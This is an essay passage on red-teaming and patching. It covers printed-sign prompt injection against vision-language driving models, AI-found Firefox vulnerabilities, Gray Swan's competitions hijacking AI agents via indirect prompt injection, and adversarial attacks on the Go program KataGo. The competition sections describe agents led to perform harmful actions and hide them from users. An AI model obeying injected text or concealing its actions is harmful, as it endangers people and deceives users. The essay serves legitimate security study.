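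The objection is also weaker against false signs, because removing a sign can't make a car brake for no reason. An attacker could put up an ordinary stop sign in the wrong place, but human drivers would see it too, and it would soon attract attention.

### Cones on robotaxis

In the best-known case of deliberate interference with robotaxis on public roads, activists used traffic cones rather than altered signs. In July 2023, members of a San Francisco group called Safe Street Rebel began placing cones on the bonnets of driverless cars run by Waymo and Cruise. Each car stayed where it was until someone removed the cone. The group was protesting against plans to let the companies expand in the city, and it encouraged others to join in. Waymo called the protests vandalism and said it would report interference with its cars to the police.

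Scharre calls this behavioral hacking. The activists relied on a rule that the cars followed every time, without breaking into the cars or causing them to misread anything. The rule was sensible, because a driverless car with an unexpected object on it ought to stop.

The behaviour is hard to patch because a car that drove off with objects on its bonnet would be more dangerous than one that stopped. A person can also block a robotaxi by standing in front of it, and no acceptable update would remove that weakness. Companies can send staff to free a car more quickly, and a city can prosecute the people responsible, but these measures reduce the harm from the failure without removing its cause.

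The protests also show why an attack that works every time may do only limited damage. The cones caused blocked lanes rather than crashes. Each cone stopped only one car, and someone had to walk up to the car, in view of its cameras, to place it. An attacker who can trigger a failure on every copy of a system over the internet is not limited in either of these ways.

There appears to be no confirmed case of anyone maliciously using an altered or projected sign to mislead a car on a public road. This gives some support to Gilmer and colleagues, because the methods have been public since 2017 and cars that read signs are common. But the support is limited because an attack could go unrecognized. If a car speeds up after misreading a sign, the driver may brake and forget about it, and an investigator who doesn't examine the sign may blame the driver or the software.

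### Cars that read

Some researchers want to build driving systems on vision-language models, which take in pictures and text and answer in words. They hope such a model can reason about unusual scenes missing from its training data. The model can also read any text in view, so attackers can use indirect prompt injection on the street as well as on web pages.

Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, tested this on a small robot vehicle. They placed another vehicle in its path, so that the right decision was to stop, and measured how often the model decided to go forward instead. They then repeated the test with a printed instruction in view, either on the obstacle or beside it:

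| Model | Wrongly goes forward, no printed text | Text on the obstacle | Text beside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.3% | 87.8% | 92.5% |
| InternVL | 17.4% | 54.3% | 42.1% |

In one of its explanations, GPT-4o wrote that the vehicle might collide with something if it moved forward, but then treated the printed text as a sign that it was safe to go.

The attack also worked in 81.8% of tests on DriveLM, a research system that answers questions about street scenes and chooses what the car should do. In a flight simulator, a drone that had always landed on the safer of two roofs chose the hazardous one in 92% of runs when that roof had a misleading sign on it.

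Printed signs do not always mislead driving systems. Burbano and colleagues show DriveLM correctly stopping for pedestrians despite some signs that told it to go. A sign tailored to a single view of a landing site succeeded 84% of the time on the images used to design it but only 48% on new ones. Signs designed to work across several scenes exploited something the scenes had in common, and they succeeded about equally often on both sets of images, at 73% and 71%.

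The Drive finds this more alarming than the older attacks because, it argues, a car that misses a stop sign will still sense cross traffic and brake, whereas a model that follows written instructions might override such safeguards. The experiments did not test whether this happens. In the DriveLM tests, the model answered questions about photographs, and no separate braking system could overrule it. Burbano and colleagues used general-purpose models without extra training for driving, and they did not test a production car. A carmaker could let a language model suggest a route and still let an independent system brake.

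The failure could be hard to repair inside the model. Burbano and colleagues argue that neither ignoring all text in the camera image nor accepting instructions only from people the system can identify suits a public street, where a car may have to obey a sign held up by a road worker it has never met. They conclude that the model has to judge whether an instruction makes sense in the circumstances.

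Current models can get that judgment wrong in both directions. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) gives two examples from edited pictures of real streets. In one, a model mistook an advertisement for an instruction and turned right. In the other, the model was told to drive forward and did so despite a genuine "Road Closed" sign. The paper's added safeguard correctly dismissed the advertisement as irrelevant. Making the model less likely to follow signs in general might have had the same effect, but it would have made the mistake at the closed road more likely.

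## Do red teams run out of new failures?

The value of repairing one failure depends on how many similar ones remain. A red team that keeps finding failures may have few left to find, or it may have found only a small fraction of them. Security researchers debated the same question about ordinary software long before anyone attacked language models.

In 2014 Schneier asked whether software vulnerabilities are sparse or dense. Geer (2015), in *The Undiscovered*, explains that the answer matters because fixing one flaw out of six is a clear improvement, but fixing one out of 6,000 has no detectable value. A yield curve, which plots the failures found against the attempts, time or money spent looking, should flatten as a sparse supply runs out but stay close to a straight line if the supply is dense.

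### Counting flaws in operating systems

Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, pointed out that finding and fixing a flaw helps only if an attacker would otherwise have found the same one. Announcing a fix also has a cost, because it tells attackers about the flaw before many users have installed the update. On Rescorla's simplest model, announcing a flaw reduces the expected damage only if

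*p* × (private damage + public damage) > public damage

Here *p* is the chance that an attacker would have rediscovered the flaw. Private damage is what attackers do while only they know about the flaw, and public damage is what they do after it is announced. If the public damage is $1 million and the private damage is $250,000, *p* must be above 80% for disclosure to reduce the expected damage. In a program with thousands of flaws, two people are unlikely to find the same one, so *p* would be much lower.

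Rescorla then looked for signs that the supply of flaws was running out in four operating systems: Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0. None showed a statistically significant fall in the number of flaws found per quarter. The reading most favourable to depletion gave flaws a half-life of about 2.5 years, and Rescorla could not rule out no depletion at all. But each system had only 39 to 111 known flaws, so a moderate decline could easily have gone undetected.

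Ozment and Schechter, in *Milk or Wine*, replied with a study of OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers put security first. They dated each flaw from the source code, because the database Rescorla used did not reliably record when flaws first appeared. Over seven and a half years, people reported 87 flaws that had been in the code since the start of that period. Reports fell from 58 in the first half to 28 in the second. The decline was slow, since half of these flaws took at least 2.6 years to be reported.

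Geer suggests treating results like these as a problem in wildlife biology. To estimate how many frogs live in a pond, a biologist can catch some, remove them, and hunt again for the same length of time. If the first hunt yields 78 frogs and the second 57, and each hunt catches the same fraction of the frogs present, the pond began with about 290:

78² / (78 − 57) ≈ 290

The same calculation for OpenBSD gives 58² / (58 − 28), or about 112 old flaws, of which about 25 would remain. Ozment and Schechter used a more complex model and estimated that people had found 67.6% of the old flaws, which would leave about 40. Both estimates suggest that the flaws were sparse, but they are rough, because a slightly smaller first count and a slightly larger second one would raise the total to several hundred.

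Neither study measured how hard people were looking for flaws. If half as many people had searched OpenBSD in the second half of the period, reports could have halved without the flaws becoming scarcer.

*An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) quotes Schneier's own answer, which falls between the two extremes. He says vulnerabilities are plentiful but unevenly distributed, so removing the easy-to-find ones makes software much more secure. If he is right, a red team's early findings are worth more than its later ones, even if it never runs out of new failures to find.

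### What AI found in Firefox

AI models have made the search for software flaws much faster. Their results on Firefox are a useful test because researchers and automated tools had already searched its code for years.

In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in two weeks, according to *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026). Mozilla, which makes the browser, rated 14 as high severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity flaws it had fixed in 2025. A stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, then found 271 more. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) reports that security bug fixes, including one for a 20-year-old bug, rose from between 20 and 30 a month in 2025 to between 60 and 70 a month in February and March 2026, and then to 423 in April.

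Firefox's bug count rose because the search had become much better, not because the browser had suddenly become many times worse. That breaks the assumption that each search catches the same fraction of the remaining bugs. With 65 bugs in March and 423 in April, the formula gives a total of about minus 12. The steady 20 to 30 bugs a month found in 2025 had also been a poor guide to what remained, since a better search could find hundreds more.

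In April, Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* nevertheless declared that "the defects are finite" and that defenders could soon find them all. Its main evidence is that an elite human researcher could have found every bug the model had found. Mozilla also argues that programmers build browsers in separate parts so that people can reason about them, which should limit how strange the remaining flaws can be.

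New vulnerabilities were still turning up in Firefox in the autumn. Security NEXT's *ブラウザ最新版「Firefox 159」が公開* (2026), a Japanese trade report, counts 167 vulnerabilities fixed in the 27 October release, 108 of them rated high. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026) reports that another company's model also found previously undisclosed flaws.

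The October figure does not necessarily show progress since April, when Firefox 150 fixed 316 bugs found inside Mozilla alone. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026), in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, explain that Mozilla has released new versions more often since September, so each one contains fixes from a shorter period. Mozilla also used to group many internally found memory bugs under one public identifier and now gives each bug its own, so the number of identifiers would jump even if the number of bugs had stayed the same.

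New code may keep the supply from ever running out. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) describes the number of undiscovered flaws with a simple balance:

change in undiscovered flaws = flaws introduced − flaws discovered − flaws removed in other ways

Deleting old code, for example, removes flaws that nobody has discovered. Searching would eventually exhaust the existing flaws if programmers introduced no new ones, but if they keep introducing them, even an excellent search will keep finding more. Errata Security's *vulns are sparse code is dense* (2016) proposed a similar compromise, arguing that flaws are sparse enough in a single program such as Chrome for repairs to improve it, but that the world has a vast amount of code, which changes quickly.

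Repairing the flaws can also take more work than finding them. More than 100 people contributed code to Mozilla's effort in the spring. Firefox's developers now spend 27% of their engineering effort on security repairs, up from about 10% a year earlier, according to the Taiwanese news report *AI抓漏量暴增 Firefox團隊近三成精力疲於修補漏洞* (何, 2026).

One of Mozilla's older repairs avoided much of this work. Several researchers had used the same general route to escape the sandbox, the barrier that keeps a web page away from the rest of the browser. Mozilla changed the browser's design to close the route instead of fixing each case separately. AI models that later searched for escapes tried this route many times and failed. Many bugs can therefore come from a few causes, in which case fixing a cause is worth far more than its share of the bug reports suggests.

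### A competition to hijack AI agents

For AI agents, the best recent yield curves come from public competitions. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on one run by the security company Gray Swan, in which 464 participants attacked 13 models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Several newer generations have since overtaken these models.

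The organisers built 41 scenarios. In each, an agent did an ordinary job, such as sorting email or reviewing code, and the participant controlled one piece of text that the agent would read. To succeed, the participant had to get the agent to carry out a specified harmful action and, in nearly all scenarios, to give the user a final answer that hid the action.

Participants made 271,588 attempts, of which 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates depend on what counts as an attempt. Participants could see an agent's response before deciding whether to submit it for judging. They submitted 67,634 responses, and 12.8% of those succeeded.

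Dziemian and colleagues describe the results as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to a single message, rather than an estimate of how often real attacks succeed. Participants could read the whole conversation before the attack and knew exactly which action to aim for. The organisers also asked companies to switch off the filters that some run alongside their models.

For every model, the total number of successful attacks rose roughly in a straight line with the number of attempts, as one would expect if failures were dense. But this trend is much less informative than it would be in a search for software bugs, because nobody in the competition repaired a model after a successful attack.

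In the pond analogy, participants put every frog back unmarked. Even if the pond held only one frog, and a hunter caught it on 3% of attempts, the total number of catches would keep rising in a straight line. A steady success rate therefore shows that weaknesses remain, but not how many there are.

The organisers removed duplicates only when two attacks on the same model and scenario had identical text, so changing one word made an attack count as new. A participant who found an attack that worked could adjust it slightly and score again, or try it on other models and scenarios. Some models' curves became steeper between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, and Dziemian and colleagues think this may be when participants discovered effective strategies and began to reuse them.

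Two yield curves from the same campaign can have very different shapes, as the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro show. Participants attacked it about 19,600 times and succeeded roughly 1,700 times, defeating it at least once in all 37 scenarios in the main part of the competition. A curve of scenarios defeated at least once therefore had to flatten at 37, while total successes kept rising to the end.

### How many different weaknesses?

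Dziemian and colleagues tried to count the strategies used in the attempts. They used a language model to label the methods in each attempt, grouped similar labels into nearly 1,000 clusters, and then reduced these to 27 strategies, which they checked by hand. The average attempt combined about four strategies.

This makes it unlikely that the 8,648 successes came from 8,648 unrelated flaws. It does not mean that the models had only 27 flaws, because the researchers chose how finely to divide the strategies and could have stopped at 1,000. A strategy also describes what an attacker does, and the same strategy might work on two models for different reasons.

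The researchers also looked for templates, meaning groups of attacks with nearly the same wording that worked in at least three scenarios. The most successful template worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. A developer who removed whatever weakness it exploits would fix failures in about half of the scenarios, but a repair that only recognised the template's wording would prevent far fewer failures.

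The five templates of this kind that the researchers report account for only 117, or about 4%, of the 2,679 successful attacks they selected for further testing. They selected at most nine attacks for each combination of model and scenario, so the selection probably underrepresents attacks that participants reused heavily.

A different version of the frog count could help here. A biologist marks the frogs from a first hunt, returns them, and sees how many of the frogs in a second hunt have marks. Geer recommends something similar for software, with three or more independent teams testing the same program. The estimated total is

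(found by the first team × found by the second team) / found by both

If one red team finds 30 distinct failures, another finds 40, and 20 are on both lists, the estimated total is 60. Together the teams have found 50, so about ten remain. If only two failures are on both lists, the estimated total is 600, and the teams have found only 68. The size of the overlap also matters for Rescorla's question about rediscovery, because a large overlap means that an attacker would probably find the same failures as the red team.

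In the competition, a single participant contributed every attack for each of the four templates that worked in the most scenarios, while nine participants contributed to the fifth. Since only one of 464 participants found each of those four, there are probably other templates that nobody found. But this is weak evidence, because the researchers grouped attacks by wording. Two people who exploited the same weakness in different words would appear to have found different templates.

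The method also tends to underestimate the total when some failures are easier to find than others. Both teams will find the easy ones, so their results overlap heavily even if many difficult failures remain. The teams must also agree on when two failures are the same. In ordinary software, two reports usually describe one bug if a single change to the code fixes both, but even there Ozment and Schechter had to decide when to merge closely related reports. People can rarely trace a trained model's failure to a line of code, so they have to judge whether two failures match by the wording of the attack or by its effect.

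### Which attacks work elsewhere

Dziemian and colleagues ran the 2,679 selected attacks again on all 13 models and two others. The attacks that had defeated the most resistant model were also the most widely useful:

| Attacks that had defeated | Success rate on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success rate on other models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | not a transfer | 44% to 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | more than 10% | 12% to 69% |
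| GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 | 1% to 5% | more than 10% |
| Qwen3 VL | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5; 25% to 64% on more vulnerable models |

The researchers relied on this asymmetry when they published part of the data, 95 attacks that had worked on Qwen but on none of the closed commercial models.

They suggest that an attack has to exploit a more fundamental weakness to overcome strong safety training, and that other models share this weakness. Selection could also explain part of the result. Only an unusually strong attack gets past the most resistant model, and such an attack will tend to work on weaker models whatever the reason for its strength. The Claude Opus 4.5 group also contained only 44 attacks. They came from the few scenarios in which that model failed, and those scenarios may have been easy for an attacker on any model.

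A success rate of 44% to 81% understates how well the attacks transfer, because some of the failures were probably chance variation between runs. The attacks did not always work twice even on the same model. For the Claude and GPT models, at least half succeeded again when the researchers repeated them on the model they had first defeated.

Failures that red teams find in a weak model reveal little about a strong one, so the developer of a resistant model may learn little from even a large public collection of attacks on weak models. Failures found in the most resistant model are likely to matter to all other developers. Attackers also have reason to target the most resistant model, since an attack that took thousands of attempts to find there may work immediately on a dozen others.

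### The larger competition of 2025

Gray Swan had run an even bigger competition in March and April 2025, which Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025) describe in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*. The competition included both attacks typed directly into a chat and instructions hidden in other material.

| | 2025 competition | Later competition |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | almost 2,000 | 464 |
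| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Attempts | about 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | more than 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Successes per attempt | about 3.4% | 3.2% |
| Scenarios in which the most resistant model failed | all | 13 of 37 |

The similar success rates are probably a coincidence, since the models, scenarios and rules differed. The last row may not mean that the best models had improved, because Claude Opus 4.5 faced only 12,000 attempts in the later competition, while the 2025 participants made about 80,000 per model on average. Participants in the later competition also had to conceal the attack from the user in nearly every scenario.

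The 2025 prizes depended partly on the total number of successes, so participants had a reason to reuse whatever worked. This made the count an even poorer guide to the number of distinct weaknesses. Reuse was often easy. With minimal changes, one template made three of Google's Gemini models break their rules in 45% to 58% of the scenarios.

As in the later study, attacks that defeated resistant models also worked on many other models, and models from the same developer tended to share weaknesses. The pattern therefore does not depend on one set of models or on the 44 attacks that defeated Claude Opus 4.5.

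### Repeated attempts on one target

A campaign's total is a poor guide to how many attempts a particular target will withstand. Estimating that requires a second kind of yield curve, which shows the share of targets an attacker has defeated after one attempt, ten attempts, a hundred and so on.

Zou and colleagues measured this with 4,700 of the successful attacks from their competition. They tested 19 models, including two that had not been in the competition. With one attempt per scenario, the models broke their rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios. With ten attempts, most models broke them in close to 100% of scenarios.

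The rise is about as fast as the retry formula predicts, since a 40% chance per attempt becomes a 99% chance over ten independent attempts. But the success rate on the first attempt is high because every attack in the set had already worked on some model. In the competition, only about 3.4% of attempts succeeded. These figures apply to an attacker who already has a collection of proven attacks, and someone without one would need many more attempts.

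The curve rises more slowly than the formula predicts when targets differ in difficulty, because the easy ones fall first. For example, a model might fail on 10% of attempts in every scenario. Another might fail on 19% of attempts in half of its scenarios and 1% in the other half, which gives the same average:

| Attempts per scenario | Scenarios defeated, equal difficulty | Scenarios defeated, unequal difficulty |
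|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 65% | 49% |
| 100 | more than 99.9% | 82% |

A single-attempt success rate cannot distinguish between these two models.

The results for Claude Opus 4.5 suggest that some scenarios were much harder than others. Participants made 12,000 attempts against the model, an average of about 324 for each of the 37 scenarios. If every attempt had had the same 0.5% chance of success, they should have defeated the model in about 30 scenarios (80%), but they did so in only 13. Part of the gap must come from how participants spent their time, because they could choose their scenarios and may have returned to the ones where they had already succeeded.

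The other 24 scenarios may contain failures that would have appeared after more attempts, or after someone found a better attack, as happened with Firefox. The competition doesn't rule this out, because a few hundred attempts can all fail even when each has a small chance of success. If that chance is 1 in 1,000, there is about a 72% chance that 324 independent attempts all fail.

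## What happens when a patched system meets a new attacker?

Nobody repaired a model during Gray Swan's competitions, so the results can't show how attackers fare against a repaired one. The clearest evidence comes from the board game Go, where researchers attacked a program, its developer patched it, and the researchers attacked it again. This cycle repeated several times.

The program is KataGo, which is free to download and plays far better than any human. Go should suit a defender well. The rules limit what an attacker can do each turn, and because KataGo learned mostly by playing against itself, it trained from the start against an opponent that was trying to win. Image classifiers sometimes lose accuracy when they become harder to fool, but nothing in Go forces a similar loss of playing strength.

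### The ring

Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. A player captures a group of connected enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. Much of the skill is in judging early whether a surrounded group will survive.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program purely to beat KataGo. It wins with a trap called the cyclic attack. The attacker places a small group of stones, lets KataGo surround it with a closed ring of stones, then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. KataGo misses many chances to save the ring. For most of the game, it typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99%, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture.

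KataGo explores possible continuations before each move, and researchers measure this search in visits, roughly the number of positions it examines. At 4,096 visits, where KataGo is much stronger than the best human players, the attacker won 97% of 1,000 games. At 10 million visits, which can take over an hour per move on a good home computer, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games.

Amateurs can beat the attacker at ordinary Go, and Adam Gleave told Scientific American that "the adversaries are still pretty weak." One of Gleave's co-authors, a Go expert, learned the trap by studying the attacker's games, then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server without computer help. The expert won even after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would almost never lose.

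The trap also works on other Go programs. The attacking program, which had practised only against KataGo, won just 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. People who understood the trap have beaten both programs and several others. Tong and colleagues found something similar with image generators, where a description of a failure in one model was enough to produce errors in others.

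This failure is highly systematic, because it recurs under a condition that people can describe in a sentence and separately built programs share it. KataGo's developer, David Wu, knew about it in advance. In a forum thread called *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, Wu recalls testing two or three other programs when the weakness first came to light, in about 2020 or 2021, and finding it in all of them. As far as Wang and colleagues know, they were the first to exploit it. Rings like these seldom form in ordinary games, so the weakness probably lost KataGo few games until someone set out to use it.

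### One easy patch and one hard one

The ring was the second weakness Wang and colleagues found. Their first attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early. The game ends when both players pass, and the attacker was ahead on points at that moment. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search.

They patched this with a simple rule that forbids KataGo from passing until passing can no longer change the result. The attacker then lost all 1,000 games. The patch weakened KataGo only slightly, since the new version won 456 of 1,000 games against the old one when neither used search. This is a class-level fix because it blocks every trick that depends on passing too early, including undiscovered ones.

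Wang and colleagues then trained a new attacker against the patched program. With the easiest route to a win closed, it found another, the ring. The new attacker also won all 1,000 games against KataGo with the passing rule switched off, so the patch had not created this weakness.

There is no equally simple rule for rings. A ring is often safe, depending on the stones around it, so a ban on rings would presumably make KataGo play worse. The developer used adversarial training instead. From December 2022, 0.08% of KataGo's practice games (about one in 1,250) began from hand-made positions in which the trap was already under way.

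The patch worked well against the old attacker. By May 2023, KataGo was beating it in 94.1% of games even without search, according to the researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against patched versions of KataGo. After about half the computation of its original training, it won 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. It still used a ring, but in a slightly different way.

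### Three defences

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences more thoroughly, training new attackers after each defence was in place. The attackers could query KataGo's network without limit but had no access to its inner workings.

KataGo's developer made the first defence by training the system on hand-made positions. By December 2023, KataGo had received more than twice as much of this training as the version from May, and it never lost to the original attacker. Retraining the attacker raised its win rate from 0% to 92%, using 8% of the computation that had gone into the defence. In February 2024, the developer added positions from the latest attacks to KataGo's training. Tseng and colleagues then trained another attacker, which used a larger, more oblong ring and won 56% of games against the May 2024 network at 65,536 visits.

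In the second defence, KataGo trained until it could reliably beat the current attacker, then the attacker trained against the improved KataGo, and so on for nine rounds. During its turns, KataGo played 18% of its practice games against the attacker, a far larger share than in the developer's version. By the end, it lost only a few percent of games to the attackers it had trained against.

The patched KataGo still lost to two new attackers, both of which used rings. The last attacker in the series won 90% of games after training with 26% of the computation used to train KataGo. Tseng and colleagues also trained a separate attacker that never played the intermediate versions, since an outsider wouldn't have access to them. It won 81% of games with less than 5% of KataGo's training computation.

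The third defence changed the type of network. KataGo and similar programs used convolutional networks, which analyse the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods of points. KataGo's developer had suggested that such a network might learn a local method of judging whether a group is safe, and that this method might fail on large groups. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program built on a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. With enough search it played at about the level of the best humans, and it won two of three games against professionals.

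A retrained attacker beat the transformer-based Go system in 78% of games at 65,536 visits, again with a ring. The original attacker, which loses to amateurs and had never played against a transformer, still won 2.5% of games at 512 visits. Convolution was evidently not the cause of the weakness, or at least not the only one. Tseng and colleagues don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would do better.

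### What the patches achieved

The patches stopped the attacks they were built to stop, and they made new attacks weaker when KataGo searched more. The figures for December 2023 also appear in *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the study:

| Program under attack | Attacker's win rate with less search | Attacker's win rate with more search |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo before the ring patches | 97% at 4,096 visits | 72% at 10 million visits |
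| KataGo in December 2023, after training on hand-made positions | 65% at 4,096 visits | 27% at 65,536 visits |
| KataGo after nine rounds, against the last attacker in the series | 90% | 42% at 65,536 visits |
| KataGo after nine rounds, against the separate attacker | 81% at 512 visits | 4% at 4,096 visits |

Search alone did little for the unpatched program, which lost most of its games even at 10 million visits. Search and patching together did much more. The separate attacker in the last row kept training but stopped improving against high levels of search, so an owner running the program at 4,096 visits per move would have been fairly safe from it. Even with 16 times as much search, that owner would still have lost 42% of games to the last attacker in the series.

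The patches gave less protection at low levels of search. After the equivalent of 500 days of computation on one graphics processor, the separate attacker was winning over 60% of games at 256 visits. The original attacker had needed longer to learn to exploit the unpatched KataGo.

The percentages of computation also make defence look more demanding than it was, because KataGo's total includes the enormous amount of computation it used to learn Go in the first place. Within the arms race, training the attackers took 18 times as much computation as training KataGo to resist them. Once a strong program exists, fixing it against a known attack is quick. Finding the attack takes much more computation, and a defender who wants to fix a weakness before anyone exploits it has to do that too.

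All these attackers also practised against a copy of KataGo that never changed, which is realistic for a program anyone can download. A company that runs its system on its own servers could watch for someone practising attacks and update the system in the meantime. Tseng and colleagues suggest defences of this kind but did not test any.

### Why nearly every attack was a ring

A human beginner who has seen the trap once can learn to avoid it, and variations on it make little difference. KataGo's ability to handle one ring did not carry over well to the next.

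The developer's explanation, given in a discussion of *Beyond the Board*, is that fights over rings differ in many ways. The ring may enclose a large secure space, a small one or none, and it may be solid or loosely connected. The stones inside it may be dead, alive or undecided. The player with the ring may be racing to capture a group outside, trying to secure the ring's own space, or both. There may also be a second ring inside the first. These five features alone allow 3 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 108 combinations, before counting the size of the ring or the number of empty points around each group.

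Ordinary fights vary as much as rings do, but KataGo sees enough of them in self-play to learn them decently. Rings are rare in self-play, and what KataGo learns from ordinary fights doesn't transfer well enough to make up for that. The developer expects any one attacker to stumble on one or two of the resulting flaws, exploit them and never discover the many others.

Some evidence suggests that the patches acted on the right part of the network. Wang and colleagues compared two positions that differed by a single stone, one with a complete ring and one without. The difference showed up mainly in a few signals deep inside the network, and adversarial training had changed those signals in a similar way. Yet the attackers could still find rings that KataGo misjudged.

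So a failure can be systematic for the attacker but close to diffuse for the developer trying to fix it. Suppose ring fights come in 1,000 kinds, KataGo misjudges 500 of them, and each round of training fixes 40: the kind the attacker used and others very similar to it. Nine rounds would fix 360 and leave 140. An attacker needs only one of those, and knowing that the remaining flaws involve rings makes it much easier to find. That knowledge is much less useful to the developer, who has to get the network to treat all ring fights as the same kind of problem, as people do.

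This counts against the simple form of the optimistic claim. Everyone involved knew what the failure was, and KataGo had thousands of examples to learn from. The claim holds only if the failures share a cause that someone can change, as with the passing trick. Failures that fit the same description may not share such a cause.

A new attacker's success doesn't show that the ring weakness can't be fixed. In the made-up example, four more rounds would have completed the fix, but the attacker's success after round nine would not have revealed that. Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might fully protect a Go program. Wang and colleagues also found that retraining the attacker against a patched KataGo took more computation for each percentage point of win rate. With much more adversarial training, attacks might eventually take too much computation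 to be practical.

The evidence for the pessimistic claim also needs some care. Most of the new attackers started as copies of an old one that already used rings, so it is unsurprising that they kept using them. Two attackers in the later study are more informative because they started from an early version that had not yet learned the trap. One of them, the separate attacker that won 81% of games after the nine rounds, still learned to use rings.

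The other found something new, which Tseng and colleagues call the gift attack. KataGo gives away two stones in a position where it would normally take one back at once, but a rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the recapture. The attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, using 6% as much computation as KataGo's training. It worked less well when KataGo searched more. The mistake is only two or three moves deep, so search exposes it more easily than it exposes a doomed ring. The developer notes that the network evaluates these positions the same way when the rule changes, probably because the rule hardly ever matters.

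Two such attackers are too few to estimate how many other kinds of weakness KataGo has. Once an attacker finds a reliable way to win, training does little to push it toward others, so rings may have dominated partly because they are easy to find.

### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

A later network design, described in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2025), alternates convolutional layers with transformer layers. On 24 games supplied by Wang and colleagues, the original attacker's chance of success was 70.44% against a purely convolutional network and 23.91% against the mixed one. That is a real improvement, but KataGo's patches looked even better in tests against the original attacker, and retraining the attacker then undid much of their benefit.

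After ruling out convolution, Tseng and colleagues suggested that self-play might be the cause, since a program that plays only itself may never explore rings. But Ju and colleagues trained both networks in their experiment on a million games between strong human players, and the convolutional one was still easy to trap, so self-play can't be the whole explanation. Rings are probably rare in human games too, and a shortage of examples would account for both results.

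KataGo has since moved to transformers. Its developers released the first version that supports them on 29 July 2026, and the main training run began switching to them in late August, according to the KataGo training site. The transformers are stronger and more efficient than the earlier networks, and by mid-September the developers thought that fixing some training problems would make them even stronger.

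Nobody appears to have published a test of these networks against a retrained attacker. Their strength at ordinary Go doesn't show whether they would withstand one, because the KataGo of 2022 was already far beyond human level when it lost 97% of its games to an attacker. Tseng and colleagues' transformer also lost to the ring attack, though it was weaker than today's networks.

### Patched language models and image classifiers

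Language models show a similar gap between old and new attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) re-tested published defences with attackers that adapted to each one. Most of the defences failed, although their developers had originally reported very few successful attacks. However, *GPT-Red* (2026) found that training attackers and defenders together does help against unfamiliar attacks.

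In Go, each patch left other weaknesses in place. A patch can also make another weakness worse, as Zhiheng Li, Ivan Evtimov and colleagues (2023) showed for image classifiers in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*. They studied shortcuts, which are clues that usually go with the right answer but aren't part of it, like the chest drains in X-rays of collapsed lungs. In one test, a classifier had to tell city cars from country cars, and both the background and an object near the car were shortcuts in the training pictures. Methods that reduced the classifier's reliance on one shortcut tended to increase its reliance on the other.

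A likely reason is that a classifier that can no longer use the background can still reduce its training error by using any other clue that predicts the label, and the nearby object is easier to learn than the shape of the car. An engineer who measured only the error caused by misleading backgrounds would conclude that the patch worked. Whether it helps overall depends on how often each clue misleads in practice and which one an attacker can fake more easily.

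### Variants of patched software flaws

Engineers often fail to repair a whole class of flaws even in ordinary software, where being able to read the code should make this easier. Google tracks zero-days, flaws that attackers exploit before a fix is available. Stone (2022), of Google's Project Zero team, found that at least nine of the 18 zero-days detected in the first half of 2022 were variants of previously patched flaws. For the whole year, Google's *The Ups and Downs of 0-days* (2023) counts 17 variants of previously reported flaws among 41 zero-days. Eight of the 17 were variants of flaws that attackers had exploited in 2020 or 2021.

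Stone describes several ways the patches failed. In Windows and in Chromium, the software behind the Chrome browser, engineers had blocked the route that a demonstration attack took but had not fixed the underlying flaw, and attackers reached it by another route. An iOS patch checked whether a number was too large but not whether it was too small. Engineers fixed a flaw in WebKit, the software behind the Safari browser, in 2013, but a change in 2016 undid the fix, and attackers were exploiting the flaw in 2022.

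The first of these resembles Waymo's school-bus recall, where removing one cause did not end the illegal passes. It also saves attackers effort, because adapting an old attack is usually easier than inventing one. Beer (2022), also of Project Zero, expects attackers to take the path of least resistance.

These variants were more avoidable than the ones in Go, because an engineer can search a program for other copies of a faulty line, while KataGo's developer has no such line to search for. Stone estimates that more thorough patches and tests could have prevented at least half of the zero-days in the first half of 2022. Google asks for patches that completely stop the exploitation of a flaw and apply the fix everywhere the flaw occurs.

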